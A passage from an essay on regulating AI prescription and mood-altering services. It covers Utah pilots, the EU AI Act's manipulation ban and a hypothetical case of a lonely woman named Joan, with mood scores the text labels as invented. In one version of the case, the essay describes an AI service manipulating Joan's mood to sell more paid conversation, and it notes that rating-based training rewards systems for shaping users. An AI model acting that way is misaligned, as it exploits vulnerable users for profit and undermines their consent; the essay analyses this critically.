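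The gap in supply is more worrying. Either Doctronic or the state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The pilot is most useful to people without a doctor, and they would have the most trouble replacing it. A patient with her own doctor would hardly notice the loss, and Utah pharmacists can supply 30 days of many drugs in an emergency. The companies also earn money when patients stay. Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and Legion charges $19 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Even a small monthly fee rewards a company for keeping a patient on a drug she might be ready to stop.

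In a newer pilot, Utah has tried more independent review. The company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams, and a physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). This arrangement would suit psychiatric renewals better than review by a company's own staff, although it still wouldn't give each patient an adviser.

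### European and international rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, a company can break it without intending the harm. This makes the ban useful when training has rewarded a system for shaping its users without anyone planning it.

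The Act's preamble states that machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality could make subliminal influence easier because they give more control over the stimuli that reach a person. It also allows lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment, if the treatment follows medical standards and the patient has explicitly consented. If a mood-altering service counts as medical, its legality therefore depends partly on whether the patient's consent was valid.

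Joan might find the ban hard to use. If the service had persuaded her to hand over her savings, she could point to the loss, but if she is contented and has stopped seeing her neighbours, she may not think anything has harmed her. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Loneliness might count as part of a person's social situation, but the Act doesn't name it.

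UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology calls on governments to strengthen rules on products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction, and to ensure that buyers get clear information. That would help someone considering a mood-lifting implant. It would offer Joan little if her service only talked to her, because conversation alone isn't neurotechnology.

### Joan's case in two versions

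Suppose that in both versions the service offers Joan an antidepressant and a warmer style of daily conversation.

In the first version, clinicians from outside the service set the level and tell her what they know about how the treatment may affect her wishes. The service earns the same whatever she decides, and it has promised to continue everything else if she refuses. She has talked to an independent adviser, and another doctor has renewed her prescription once.

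In the second case, the service both sets the level and advises her. It charges by the hour of conversation and has not said what would happen if she refused.

After six months, a judge arranges the same break in both versions. Joan comes off the tablets gradually, and a volunteer keeps her company. The mood scores are invented and out of 10.

| | Clinicians set the level | The service sets the level |
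|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Mood 3; agrees to a level of 6 | Mood 3; agrees, with no level stated |
| After six months | Mood 6; wants to continue | Mood 9; wants to continue |
| One week after the last tablet | Mood 3; wants it back | Mood 1; pleads for it back |
| Eight weeks after the last tablet | Mood 4; wants it back | Mood 4; refuses |

In the first version, Joan was free to refuse, because she knew she would lose nothing and had seen that the alternative worked. In the second, she had good reason to fear for her prescriptions and her company, and the only advice came from the party that wanted her to agree, so her consent fails on this question. The judge still has to go through the other questions, because the answers affect what should happen to her now.

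In the first version, she understood enough to consent to a better mood. Nobody could tell her exactly what it would be like, but she knew the level, the date it would end and the chance that her wishes would shift. In the second, she knew only that she would feel better. She didn't know how far the service would go, or that it would earn more if she talked longer.

The judge should give little weight to what Joan says in the first week in either version, since withdrawal may explain it. At eight weeks, the first Joan has said yes in both states, so her treatment can resume. The second Joan's treatment stops because she refuses. Her low mood alone doesn't explain the refusal, as the service might claim, since the first Joan's mood is also 4 and she says yes. The second Joan's reasons come from the break, when she saw from her bank statements how much the conversations had cost and learned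 that a neighbour had given up calling because she never answered the door.

Her approval at six months is stronger evidence in the first version, because she told the adviser what she liked, including better sleep, and what she would change. In the second, it is very weak evidence, because a mood of 9 would have made her approve of almost anything.

The first version is treatment, or close to it, with a modest aim and an end. In the second, the improved mood is a real benefit, but the service also used it to sell more conversation to a lonely woman, which is manipulation. A flat fee removes the company's financial reason for doing this. But if the developers train the system on users' ratings, the incentive to influence users remains, so even in the first version an evaluator should compare Joan's wishes with the adviser's notes.

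In the first version, Joan's consent is valid for a level of 6 until the next renewal date. It doesn't cover any other change in what she wants, and the clinicians should stop if she objects to one.

In the second case, her consent was never valid, and the service wronged her even though she was glad for months. It should not restart the adjustments. It should keep renewing her prescriptions, paying her bills and talking to her in its ordinary style until others can take over, because withdrawing these now would punish her for refusing. If she still wants help with her mood, she can ask another doctor.

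If the second Joan had said yes at eight weeks, her answer would not have made the original agreement valid, but it would have been a reason to offer her the treatment again on the first Joan's terms, with outside clinicians setting the level and another supplier ready before she answered.
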